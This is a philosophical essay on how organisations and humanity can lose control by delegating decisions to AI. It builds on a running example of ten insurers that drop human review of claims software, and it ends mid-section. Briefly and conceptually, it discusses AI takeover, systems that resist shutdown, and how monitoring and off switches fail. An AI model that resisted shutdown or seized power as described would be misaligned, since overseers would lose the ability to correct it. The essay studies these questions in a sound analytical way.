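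### Giving up control willingly

A company may delegate to AI voluntarily and still lose control, so showing that people chose to delegate does not refute the claim that they have lost control. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a person who sells himself into slavery. The sale may be entirely voluntary, but it leaves him with no freedom, and Mill argues for this reason that the law should not enforce the contract.

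People can exercise, lend, surrender or lose control. An insurer *exercises* control over its claims when its staff decide them or check the software's decisions. It *lends* control when the software decides but the company can take the decisions back at a cost it can bear, and still knows enough to notice when it should. It *surrenders* control when it knowingly gives up the ability to take the decisions back, for instance by selling its claims business to a software company without keeping a right to buy it back. It *loses* control when that ability disappears without anyone deciding to give it up, as when the last experienced reviewers retire and nobody has trained replacements.

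These distinctions do not depend on whether the delegation was voluntary. The weak insurer may have delegated non-voluntarily but only lent control, if it could rehire its reviewers once its finances recovered. A solvent insurer that delegated freely may lose control ten years later because it let its expertise lapse. Passive loss of control usually happens the second way, when people lend control and then neglect what they would need to get it back.

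The difference between surrender and loss also matters to regulators. A surrender of control happens on a particular day, so a regulator can forbid it or, as Mill wanted, refuse to enforce it. If an insurer loses control gradually as its reviewers retire one by one, it never signs an agreement that a regulator could forbid or refuse to enforce.

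## What it takes for one person or organisation to stay in control

Philosophers and engineers have described in more detail what a company needs to stay in control when it delegates decisions to software. They mostly agree about ordinary cases, but they disagree about whether a company is still in control if it has a working off switch but can't afford to use it.

### Three versions of one insurer

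Take one of the ten insurers after all ten have dropped review. It loses 6 million a year compared with the old market. If it stopped its software and had people judge doubtful claims again, it would lose 9 million. Experienced people will come back only on yearly contracts, so it cannot stop the software for just a few weeks. Imagine three versions of this company.

The *auditing insurer* has kept a few experienced reviewers, at negligible cost. Each month they re-examine 500 random claims, and they can stop the software if they find something wrong. The company has large reserves.

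The *blind insurer* has the same reserves and the same off switch, but it no longer employs anyone who can recognise a badly settled claim. Its executives see how many claims the software settled, how fast, and for how much money.

The *cornered insurer* differs from the auditing insurer only in how much money it has. It has the same audit, equally good reviewers and the same switch. But it is the financially weak company, which fails if it loses more than 7 million a year, so stopping the software would bankrupt it.

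### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that a goal must not be a "foregone conclusion", so wanting the sun to rise doesn't amount to controlling the sunrise. Hoping to win a lottery isn't control either, because it doesn't reliably produce a win. A person or organisation reaches its goals by using a system, which can include people as well as machines. An insurer's system, for example, is its software, staff, rules and off switch. Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for being in control, drawing largely on cybernetics, the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves.

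**Setting and resetting goals.** Someone in control can give up a lesser goal to protect a greater one. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save most of her holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose all of it if she insists on the original one. Likewise, an insurer that told its software to settle every claim within a day might find that fast settlement attracts fraud, and relax the target. All three versions of the insurer can change the instruction, but the blind insurer has no way of knowing that it should.

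To stay in control, a system needs a **working loop** in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do, and intervenes. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature. The blind insurer can intervene, but it cannot sense a wrongly settled claim or judge what to do about one.

The auditing insurer's loop catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the software normally settles 2% of claims wrongly, so the reviewers find about 10 errors in each month's sample. If the rate rises to 5%, they will find about 25 and will almost certainly notice the change. But if a new kind of staged accident appears in one claim in 5,000, a month's sample has less than a one in ten chance of including one. Over a year, the chance is about 70%. Complaints won't make up for this, because people who are wrongly paid seldom complain.

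**Control requires enough capacity.** A heater must be strong enough for a blizzard, and its thermostat must read the temperature often enough to be useful. More generally, a system needs enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs it, a requirement the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. Chin and colleagues hold that only what a system *will* do counts towards this requirement, not everything it *can* do. If the owner has capped the heater's power to save fuel, the room will get cold in a blizzard that the heater could have handled at full power.

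Their example of lost capacity is the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna reduced its staff, later admitted it had gone too far, and started hiring again. One could also argue that Klarna stayed in control, because it noticed the problem and could still reverse course.

To stay in control, an organisation needs its parts to be aligned. If a delivery company pays drivers a bonus whenever they scan a parcel's barcode at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the parcel and keep it. Similarly, if an insurer paid its audit team a bonus for low error rates, the team could earn it by finding fewer errors.

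The last two requirements often conflict. Strict rules keep the parts working towards the same goal, but they limit how each part can respond to surprises, such as the staged accident that no rule covered.

Chin and colleagues also hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A driver who steals a truckload of goods controls the truck, but his employer has lost control of the delivery. When the Titanic sank, its captain lost control of the ship and of his own life. Some passengers lost their belongings and reached New York late, but still achieved their larger goal of getting to America alive. An insurer can likewise control its claims software without controlling whether it survives as a company.

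### Influence, direction and reasons

Controlling something takes more than having a large effect on it. Pettit (2013) argues in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, that citizens control a state only if they have influence over it and that influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. If the blind insurer's executives stopped the software every time a newspaper printed a complaint, they would have a great deal of influence over claims without steering them towards any particular outcome.

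Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, also describes a case where one person holds another's passport and, on terms the owner proposed, may return it only at a week's notice. The holder can refuse to give it back today, but the owner remains in control because she set the terms. Similarly, an insurer might program its software to refuse any payment above a fixed limit, so that no executive can favour a friend. The software then constrains the executives on terms the company set.

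John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza approach control through moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they describe a learner driver who turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have used his controls to make the car go right anyway. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she did steer it right herself. They call this *guidance control*, and distinguish it from *regulative control*, which requires the power to bring about a different result.

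A person has guidance control when she acts from a mechanism of her own, such as deliberation, that responds to reasons. Through it she must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and in at least some circumstances it must lead her to act on a good reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about individuals, so applying the idea to an insurer means treating the board's way of making decisions as the mechanism. The cornered insurer's board then has guidance control, because it understands the auditors' findings and would stop the software if the company had more money. The blind insurer's board lacks guidance control over how claims are settled, because it would not recognise a reason to stop.

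### Control through someone or something else

A person who delegates work does not necessarily lose control of it, because control can be indirect, as Nyholm (2022) points out in *A new control problem?*. A driver controls a car directly with the steering wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by telling a chauffeur where to go. People have only indirect control over some things, such as their moods. Nobody can simply decide to be cheerful, but a person who knows that jazz cheers her up can put some on.

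Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in rain or when tired, while a beginner may manage only in good conditions, where their control may look just as good.

Nyholm lists five aspects of control, which a person can have to different degrees:

- whether the thing follows one's values or instructions
- whether one understands it
- whether one can monitor it
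- whether one can intervene, and how precisely
- whether one can change or stop it

Different people may hold different aspects of control. An insurer's supplier might understand the software, its claims department might monitor the results, and its board might be the only body that can stop it. Even with every aspect covered, the company could still respond badly to a problem if the three never talk to each other.

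He also suggests that an organisation's control over its AI can be a form of self-control, because the organisation acts through the system. Losing that control would be a little like getting drunk and then losing control of one's car. The comparison fits the blind insurer, which let its own judgement lapse while the software did as instructed.

Di Nucci's *The Control Paradox* (2020) starts from the paradox that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that it will take control from them. In *Are drones out of control?* (2016), he denies that handing critical tasks to a machine must reduce overall control. Chin and colleagues illustrate his paradox with a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock. The shepherd does not direct each sheep, and would probably control the flock less well if he tried.

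The auditing insurer may have gained control in this way. When fifty reviewers settled doubtful claims, two of them might have treated the same claim differently, and a new policy took months to reach everyone. Now the company can change a rule in the evening and apply it to every claim the next morning. It has less control over how each claim is settled but more over its policy as a whole.

The fear in Di Nucci's paradox can still come true. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear machines, and that the hard part is finding the limits of "sustainable delegation". The blind insurer has passed one of those limits. It too can change a rule overnight, but nobody there can tell whether the new rule is better than the old one.

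### How the accounts judge the three insurers

None of these authors wrote about insurers, so the verdicts below apply their accounts to a new case.

| Account | Auditing insurer | Blind insurer | Cornered insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | In control of its claims, except for faults too rare for the audit to catch | Not in control, because it cannot sense or judge errors | In control of its claims while remedies are affordable, but not of its survival |
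| Pettit | In control, because it imposes a direction on the software | Has influence without direction | Directs the software, but has too little influence over the market |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Has guidance control | Lacks guidance control over how claims are settled | Has guidance control |
| Nyholm | Has indirect and fairly robust control | Can stop the software, but cannot understand or monitor its errors | Has every aspect of control, but in fragile form |
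| Di Nucci | Delegated and may have gained control | Delegated and lost control | Kept control of the task, but perhaps not sustainably |

All three companies delegated the same decisions to the same software, so delegation alone cannot explain why the verdicts differ. Under every account, the auditing insurer can count as in control even though no person there settles doubtful claims. The blind insurer has a working off switch, but under every account it lacks something essential to control. A law that required only an off switch would treat these two companies alike.

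Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also treat the adoption of AI as delegation. They ask whether anyone can understand the decisions, reverse the delegation, and challenge the decisions. The blind insurer can't understand its software's decisions, and the cornered insurer can't, at least in practice, reverse the delegation. The ability to challenge a decision matters most to the person whose claim the software refused. The auditing insurer could be fully in control of its claims and still give that person nobody to appeal to.

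### When stopping costs too much

The hard case is an insurer that would suffer severe losses to competitors if it stopped using AI. In one sense it still has full power to stop, because the software will shut down if the board gives the order. Similarly, a ship's captain can throw the cargo overboard in a storm even if the loss will ruin him.

But people also judge power by what someone must give up to use it. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that a measure of one person's power over another should take this into account. A minister who can get a road built by making a phone call has more power over road building than a resident who would have to spend her life savings, even though both can get the road built.

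Suppose the software develops a fault that only stopping it would cure. The auditing insurer would lose 9 million a year if it stopped the software, and 6 million plus the cost of the fault if it carried on, so it will stop if the fault costs more than 3 million a year. The cornered insurer can survive a fault that costs up to 1 million, but a larger one will bankrupt it even if it stops the software.

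The organisation still has some control, because most faults can be fixed without stopping the software altogether. For example, it could add a rule or send one type of claim to a person. It can afford any such fix that costs up to 1 million a year. After another bad year, it might be able to afford only half as much. It would then have less control over the software, even though nobody had changed the software, the auditors or the switch.

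Two examples from Chin and colleagues support the view that cost can reduce control, though they do not discuss a company in exactly this position. In one, a heater fails in a blizzard because its owner wanted to save fuel. In the other, an organisation would like to change its goals but keeps the old ones because replacing the AI system built to pursue them would be immensely expensive.

Some powers work even when using them would do too much harm. A country with nuclear weapons can influence its enemies without firing any, because they fear that it might. The insurers' software has no aims and fears nothing, so the possibility of being switched off won't make it behave any better. An off switch that the company will never use therefore gives it no control over the software.

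The switch may matter more to other people. Suppose the software starts refusing valid claims from injured cyclists, which saves the cornered insurer money. Its board could still stop the software and accept bankruptcy, but the switch gives cyclists some protection only if the board would actually do that. A regulator who counts an off switch as a safeguard should therefore ask how much money the company would be willing to lose by using it. She could also make the switch less expensive to use. An emergency loan to cover the extra 3 million for a year would let the cornered insurer stop the software and stay in business while it fixed the fault.

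The company therefore still has the power to stop, but the losses from stopping reduce what it can achieve by using that power. Fischer and Ravizza's account captures the first point and Chin and colleagues' the second, so they lead to different verdicts on the cornered insurer. Guidance control is more relevant to whether the board is answerable for running the software, while the ability to reach goals is more relevant to whether the company will correct its errors.

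#### The software and the market

The cornered insurer still controls its software, but it can no longer both stay solvent and have people judge doubtful claims, so it has lost control of that combination of goals. It did both easily when all ten companies kept their reviewers. Now its rivals' decisions cost it 9 million a year, and no instruction to the software can recover that money.

Pettit describes states in a position similar to the cornered insurer's. Any state could in principle give up its power, but none dares to, for fear that others would take over its people and territory. He adds in a note, citing Olsaretti, that a state's choice to stay in existence is not voluntary. He therefore thinks it more useful to ask how a particular state uses its power than whether it should have any. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to demand that the insurer give up its software on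 its own. We can more usefully ask how carefully it audits, which errors it corrects, and whether it would support a rule binding all ten companies. Whether the ten together had any control to lose is a separate question, because it depends on what a group can do.

### Whether every failure is a loss of control

One objection to defining control by whether people reach their goals is that every failure would then count as a loss of control. A football team would have lost control if it lost a match, and so would a shop that reached its sales target a day late.

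Chin and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this objection because they require reliability, not success every time. Someone who sets a reasonable goal and has a system that will probably reach it is in control, even if the goal goes unmet. If engineers want a machine to run 95% of the time, an occasional breakdown does not mean they have lost control of it. Likewise, the auditing insurer can wrongly pay one claim in fifty and remain in control.

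A company can also succeed without being in control, just as a broken thermostat does no harm on a mild day. The blind insurer may have an excellent year in which its software makes no more mistakes than usual. But nobody there would have noticed if the software had made twice as many, so the good result was partly luck.

The objection is harder to answer in cases of bad luck or weakness. If an extraordinary storm uses up an insurer's reserves, then by Chin and colleagues' account the insurer lost some control, because it lacked the capacity to meet a disturbance. Most people would say it was unlucky. Chin and colleagues can reply that it lost control of its solvency but not of its staff or its claims. That reply is consistent, but it means a reader learns very little from the phrase "lost control" alone. Anyone who uses the definition should also name the goal that is out of reach and the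 requirement that failed. For example, the blind insurer can't reach the goal of settling claims correctly because it lacks a working loop. The cornered insurer lacks the capacity to stay solvent while having people judge doubtful claims.

The definition can also be too generous, because an organisation could stay in control by lowering its goals. Chin and colleagues let what counts as attainable and reliable depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. If the blind insurer gives up on accuracy and aims only to settle every claim within a day, it will reach its goal almost every time. Chin and colleagues do count it as a failure when a new goal undermines a higher one, such as treating customers fairly. But if the company gives up the higher goal too, nothing counts as a failure under their definition. One remedy is to judge a company by the goals it had before it delegated, unless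 it can give a reason for changing them other than no longer being able to reach them.

Reaching one's goals can also depend on someone else's goodwill. Suppose a supplier can rewrite the auditing insurer's software whenever it likes, and the insurer cannot stop it. The supplier happens to want what the insurer wants, so the insurer gets good results year after year. On a simple reading of Chin and colleagues' definition, the insurer is in control. Pettit would disagree, because the insurer, like a slave with a kind master, gets what it wants only while someone else allows it.

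Nyholm's idea of robustness could repair the definition. An insurer should count as reliably reaching its goals only if it would still reach them under a reasonable range of changes, including a new owner at its supplier, a poor financial year and a type of fraud it has not seen before. The auditing insurer would still reach its goals in a poor year but not if its supplier changed owners, and it might take more than a year to notice the new fraud.

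## Whether firms, states or humanity together have control to lose

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* retells G. A. Cohen's example of ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them may use the key to leave, but the door opens just wide enough for one person, then closes, and nobody inside can ever open it again. As long as nobody leaves, each of the ten is free to go, but they are not free to go together. Cohen was thinking of workers, any one of whom might climb out of the working class although the class as a whole could not.

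The insurers are in the reverse position. Together, the ten companies can ensure that they all keep human review, though none of them can ensure it alone. If that joint power is a kind of control, it matters whether they still have it after they have all dropped review.

### What a group can secure

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) gives an exact meaning to claims about what groups can do. Its *coalition logic* treats any set of players as a coalition, from a single player to all of them. A coalition C is *effective* for a set of outcomes X if its members have a joint choice that guarantees an outcome in X whatever the other players choose. The coalition must make this choice without knowing what the others will choose.

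An insurer that keeps its reviewers guarantees that at least one company in the market has them, but it cannot guarantee a second, because all nine rivals might drop theirs. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger groups.

| Companies that keep review together | Companies with review, at least | Yearly loss to the whole market, at most | Yearly loss to each member, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
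| 1 | 1 | 54 million | 9 million |
| 5 | 5 | 30 million | 5 million |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

One company acting alone can therefore provide something of value, an insurer for customers who want a person to check their claims. That could cost the company 9 million a year, which would bankrupt the financially weak insurer. Coalition logic doesn't capture this cost because it describes only what players can bring about, not what they want or can afford.

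Only all ten companies can secure review across the whole market. Nine are not enough, because the tenth can always drop out.

Suppose all ten insurers have reviewers on Monday and none has them on Tuesday. The table is the same on both days, and every company can still choose either policy, so every group can secure what it could before. By Pauly's test, the insurers have lost a good result but no ability. They would lose ability only if some of their choices disappeared, for instance because no experienced reviewers were left to hire, which would take longer than a day.

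### A plan on paper

A group can bring about an outcome only if its members can find a joint choice that would produce it, agree on that choice and hold each other to it. If ten companies all want the same kind of market but don't get it year after year, it sounds odd to say that they *can* have it.

Hawke's *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* makes part of this objection precise. Two generals are camped on separate hills near an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time and lose otherwise, but they cannot communicate and never agreed on an hour. Coalition logic counts them as able to win because attacking together at dawn is a joint choice that guarantees victory. However, attacking together at noon would also guarantee it, and neither general knows which hour the other will pick. Hawke concludes that they cannot enforce victory, although they might win by luck.

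Generals who can talk to each other may still fail. They might have to strike when the guard changes without either knowing when that is, or one might wrongly believe that her ally's army is useless and attack alone. Hawke thinks it makes little difference whether we say that such generals lack the ability to win or that they have an ability they don't know how to use.

The insurers have a different problem, which Hawke's logic for groups that cannot communicate helps explain. It assumes that each member treats the group's goal as its own, and that nobody knowingly does something that guarantees failure. Suppose a market has just two insurers, whose goal is that both keep review. Each knows that dropping its own review would alone defeat the goal, and that the other knows this too, so both keep their reviewers without communicating. Real insurers fail because they do not treat the shared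 goal as their own, since each gains 3 million a year by defeating it. Hawke notes that players in a prisoner's dilemma would probably not cooperate just because they could talk. They would also need binding commitments.

The insurers would also face the generals' problem if they had a more modest goal. If the ten agreed only that five of them should keep review, they would have to choose among 252 possible groups, and each company would prefer a group that excluded it.

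Not everyone thinks a group must be organised before it can act. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held considered strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attacker, and any reasonable person can see what to do. Held argued that we can sensibly hold such a collection responsible for not acting, although it has no leader and no way of making decisions. Schmid argues in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* that the strangers can be a suitable target for blame, even though they never teamed up, if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

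The insurers have that knowledge at least as clearly as the passengers do. But an insurer gains 3 million by holding back, and passengers have no such incentive to stay seated. Held and Schmid give good reason to think that an unorganised group can be capable of acting, but much less reason to think so where every member profits from holding back.

Held's second case is closer to that of the insurers. Passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him. No single action is obvious, so Held thought they might be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one. The ten insurers may be unable to keep review as things stand, but able to set up a body that could make them keep it.

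### What a binding vote adds

Such a body can give a group abilities that its members lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates effectiveness with the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No state could adopt or block one alone. The three largest could together adopt one whatever the others did, and any two of those three could block one.

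A group can have control even if one of its members has none. Luxembourg had one vote, but that vote never decided whether a Commission proposal reached the 12 votes it needed, because any combination of the other five states' votes added up to an even number.

If the insurers had a rule under which any seven votes for human review bound all ten companies, seven companies could secure a result that now takes all ten. Each board would also be choosing a policy for the whole market, not only for its own company, and every company does better with review everywhere than with review nowhere. Directors who had dismissed their own reviewers would therefore have a selfish reason to vote for review.

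A group can also act far more reliably if it doesn't need unanimity. Suppose each of ten companies' boards has a 90% chance of supporting review when someone asks, independently of the others. The chance that all ten support it is only about 35%, but the chance that at least seven do is about 99%. With a hundred companies, all the boards would support review only about once in 38,000 tries.

States are the best-known groups with rules of this kind. A legislature can bind people who voted against a law, and a regulator can impose human review on an insurer that doesn't want it. If the insurers' country had a regulator with that power, the regulator had control over human review even if it never used it, although the ten companies did not have that control.

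There is usually no such authority between states, so a government facing armed rivals is in much the same position as an insurer. Chin and colleagues compare arms races between states to prisoner's dilemmas, which can leave every side at greater risk. They add that AI, unlike earlier new weapons, affects what armies will do as well as what they can do. A state that brings AI into its command system because a rival might be doing so can keep every legal power over its own forces and still have no way to end the race.

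### Humanity as a whole

Chin and colleagues say that humanity differs in kind from a firm or a state because it has no defined place where authority lies, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from the dealings of billions of people through markets, culture and the spread of ideas. They still think humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" for most of its history, and they describe control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future.

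Chin and colleagues' clearest example is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them and enforced the ban, and the layer has been gradually recovering. This response had all three parts of a control loop. But the loop depended on laboratories, governments and a treaty, so it is better evidence that states can sometimes exercise control together than that eight billion people can. Chin and colleagues also mention the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the United Nations' development goals. These show governments setting goals together, but setting goals is only half of what their definition of control requires.

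They also see strength in variety, because many separate institutions make different mistakes and a single shock rarely brings them all down. They worry that this variety is shrinking, since by late 2025 three companies held an estimated 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

This shows what Pauly's test misses in the insurers' case. Suppose that each company's reviewers have a 20% chance of spotting a new type of fraud within a year, independently of the others, and that word spreads once anyone spots it. With ten teams, the chance that the market learns of the fraud is about 89%. With one team it is 20%, and with none the companies find out only when the losses show up in their accounts. Nobody designed this warning system or voted to abolish it, but it stopped working when the last reviewers left. The ten companies could rebuild it, so they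 keep their ability in Pauly's sense, but until they do, the market is much less able to notice what is going wrong.

#### The unanimity test

A participant in a 2026 online discussion of gradual disempowerment suggested a concrete definition of human control. In its extreme version, humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chose would happen.

But "chose" can mean several things. If it means that everybody does their part, the test is too easy to pass. The insurers pass even at their worst, because review would return if all ten companies brought it back. Humanity would fail only if machines or circumstances could defeat the combined efforts of everyone alive. The test might therefore detect a takeover by AI systems that resist shutdown, but it could hardly ever detect a collective-action failure.

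If "chose" means everybody wants the result, the test is too strict. All ten insurers want a market with review and don't get one. Drivers in a traffic jam all want it to clear, and it would be strange to conclude from this that humanity has lost control.

The most useful reading is that everybody *votes* for the result, and humanity has control over something if a procedure would turn that vote into action. The insurers have no such procedure of their own, although their country may have one. But this reading gives no reason to insist on unanimity, which real procedures rarely require and large groups almost never reach.

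Weaker versions of the test have a different difficulty, because they could imply that people already lack control, before AI makes any difference. A majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot simply order a particular company to switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company and changing the law takes time. But citizens can change those protections through their legislature, and a supermajority that cared enough could probably get a law passed, unless it left out most of the people with power. Control that is slow can still be control, and Chin and colleagues suggest that slowness may even be an advantage when humanity sets its goals.

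Even a perfect voting procedure would not give people control if something else were shaping their votes. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they switched back. If such effects grew large enough, people might have little say in their own political preferences, even if they always got what they voted for.

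The test also doesn't measure how power is divided among people. Humanity would pass even if one dictator got everything she ordered, because any unanimous choice would include hers. It would be misleading to say that humanity was in control of that world when only the dictator was.

### The argument that there was never any control

In *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee answers no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He asks who "we" are supposed to be, and calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd".

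*Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) argues that technology develops through something like evolution, with engineers supplying the mutations, and that people are wrong to see it as the product of deliberate design. Lee illustrates this with a remark by the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Every boat is copied from an earlier one, and a badly made boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. In the same way, the tools programmers use and the culture that receives their products shape software more than the programmers' decisions do. Technology also changes its users, who then change the technology, so each attempt to steer it alters the conditions for the next. Lee adds that even if every designer made ethical decisions, this would give little assurance against bad results.

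The insurers' history could support him. Suppose the software used to be worse, so that each company that dropped review cost every company 5 million a year instead of 1 million. A company that dropped review would then have saved 4 million and lost 5 million, so each kept its reviewers out of self-interest. Later the software improved, the loss fell to 1 million, and all ten dropped review. Each ended up 6 million a year worse off because the software had improved.

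In the earlier years, the ten insurers had the market they wanted because their separate interests happened to align, not because they had chosen it together. A town with no fire brigade can go for years without a fire, and when one breaks out, the town has not lost its ability to fight fires, because it never had any. By the same reasoning, the insurers did not lose collective control when they dropped review. They had never had it, but now they needed it.

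Lee's argument goes too far, however, when applied to all of humanity and all technology. He treats control as something close to designing an outcome from the top down, which almost nobody can do with anything large. But control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it without ever having had all of it. A farmer does not design the weather or the wheat market, for example, but she has more control over her harvest than someone who scatters seed and walks away.

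Lee himself allows for this when he writes that people can still "nudge" technology through incentives and penalties, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. A supertanker's captain controls it, even though it responds slowly. If people can nudge technology now, they could lose that ability, and it would be natural to call that a loss of control. Lee also recommends rules about how people use technology as well as how companies design and sell it. For the insurers, that would mean rules for the ten companies as well as for the developer of their software. Such rules assume that some public body has enough control to make and enforce them.

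The ozone treaty is also evidence against the claim that nobody ever had control, because its parties set a goal they were not certain to reach and largely reached it. Lee's argument is strongest against unorganised groups, so it gives good reason to doubt that "humanity" lost control when firms delegated, but it is weakest against states and does little to show that legislatures and regulators have no control to lose.

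### Counting one person at a time

One could also try to drop collective control and ask only how each member fares. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* does this for Cohen's room. It argues that a society's freedom is the total of its members' freedom, and that the prisoners are unfree because each has power over the rest. Any of them could walk out and lock the others in for good. A prisoner could prevent this by leaving first, but would then be doing the same terrible thing to the other nine.

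One argument for counting individuals rather than groups is that everyone belongs to countless groups. A person may be a worker, a churchgoer, a hip-hop fan and one of many people with the same surname. Anyone who believes in collective freedom has to say which of these groups matter, and the same is true of collective control. The ten insurers seem a natural group because they share a market, but their decisions also affect policyholders, reviewers and the cyclist whose claim the software refused. A group that included policyholders might not want human review restored if it raised their premiums. Treating humanity as the group avoids this choice, but humanity almost never acts as a group.

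For the insurers, counting individuals does reveal a loss, because the best result open to each company has fallen from a gain of 3 million to a loss of 6 million. Each company can still do everything it could before, but its good options always depended on what its rivals did. An insurer has much less power over another than a prisoner has, though, since it can cost the other only 1 million a year. It can also respond by dropping its own reviewers, although this would hurt eight other companies that might have done nothing wrong.

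This way of counting shows who is worse off and by how much. It is less useful for repairing the market, because no company can restore its old options alone. Companies would have to act together, so a regulator still has to ask what they can do as a group.

### Three forms of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways people could become disempowered. He considers AI systems that actively seize power and sets aside cases in which widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. Competitive delegation is closer to the cases he sets aside, so his categories need some adjustment to fit it.

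*Domination* is illegitimate power over another person. A basketball coach has power over her players when she decides how they train, but she does not dominate them, because they consent and she acts for their benefit. When the insurers' software refuses an injured cyclist's valid claim, the insurance company holds the power over her. The software does not dominate anyone, because it has no will to impose. Whether the company's power is legitimate depends on what the cyclist can do about the refusal.

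*Incapacitation* is the loss of power to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter, form friendships and do something meaningful. A few wrongly settled claims fall well short of this. If lenders, hospitals and employers all stopped checking their software, some people might be shut out of housing, treatment and work at once, which would incapacitate them. But other people would gain from cheaper and faster services. Bales points out that one party can gain this sort of power without another losing it, since a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power and so do her patients. Whether delegation incapacitates people therefore depends on how well the delegated work turns out.

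*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales includes every way people might have that influence, from democratic consultation to the whims of a dictator. He expects disenfranchisement mainly from AI systems whose goals cover long periods and large scales, because only such systems have much reason to take charge of society as a whole. A system with a narrow task, such as advising on a single stock trade within the next minute, would have little use for that kind of control.

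The insurers' software has the narrow task of settling the claim in front of it. But Bales allows in a note that many narrow systems could together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to. He sets this possibility aside because modelling it would take a paper of its own. This form of disempowerment fits competitive delegation best, because it requires no AI system to seek power and could come about through thousands of small, separate decisions.

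Bales also links disenfranchisement to a loss of *power-with*, the ability to act with others towards shared ends. The ten insurers need this ability and don't have it. But in the history where better software led them to drop review, they lacked it from the start, so they didn't lose it. Ten insurers have not disenfranchised humanity, and their boards still decide what the software does. Delegation like theirs would disenfranchise humanity only if it spread through many institutions and the people affected could no longer change it by any means, including through the state.

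Bales notes that disempowerment is not necessarily bad, giving the example of a cruel dictator who loses control of a society.

### Criteria that could still decide the question

Several tests for collective control remain after these arguments, and they give different answers for the ten insurers.

| Test | Before the ten dropped review | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Some joint choice by the ten would secure review everywhere | Yes | Yes |
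| A company can have that market, given what its rivals are doing | Yes | No |
| Someone in the market would probably notice a new type of fraud | Yes | No |
| The ten have a procedure that binds a reluctant member | No | No |
| A regulator could order review back | If the law gives her the power | If the law gives her the power and reviewers are available |

The first test works best as a minimum requirement. A group that fails it has certainly lost control of the result, but a group that passes may have only a theoretical plan. The second test mainly shows that rivals have changed their behaviour. It explains why each company feels trapped, although its earlier success also depended on those rivals.

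The third test best supports the claim that the market lost some control the day the reviewers left, because a group that cannot notice a problem cannot correct it. The fourth best supports the claim that the companies had little collective control in the first place. Someone who accepts both can say that the market lost an unplanned safeguard and that the ten companies had no way to decide together to keep it.

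Under the fifth test, the state has control over human review if anyone does, and the companies' decisions do not immediately remove it. The regulator keeps that control only as long as she can tell that claims are being mishandled and can still find people able to review them.

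## How delegation becomes hard to reverse

On the day the ten insurers drop human review, they could easily bring it back, because the reviewers still know the job and most of them need work. Ten years later, the companies would have to find people to do a job that nobody has done since, in a market that has adjusted to working without human reviewers. Review could become this hard to restore even if nobody banned it.

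### How the insurers' choice hardens

Reviewers' skills fade first. A former claims reviewer who now sells policies gets slower at spotting a false invoice, and she never sees the kinds of fraud that appear after she leaves. Then the company loses its experienced staff and their records. Reviewers retire, and their notes on why they refused certain claims disappear when the company replaces its filing system. A newcomer can't learn the job from the software's past decisions, because nobody knows which of them were wrong.

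The amount of work also grows beyond what the people who used to do it could handle. Suppose an insurer's 50 reviewers could each check 20 doubtful claims a day, or 1,000 in total. Once the software pays claims within an hour, customers file more small ones, and doubtful claims rise to 5,000 a day. The company would now need 250 reviewers to check them all.

Other businesses come to depend on the speed. Garages that used to wait three days for an insurer's money now expect it the same afternoon, and keep less cash in the bank. If the insurer brought back human review, some garages could not pay their suppliers, so they would oppose it.

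The reviewers also lose the bargaining power their work gave them. When fifty reviewers could delay a company's claims by walking out, its directors had to listen if the reviewers said a rule was unfair to injured cyclists. Once the reviewers are gone, nobody in the company can make that threat.

### Evidence that skills fade

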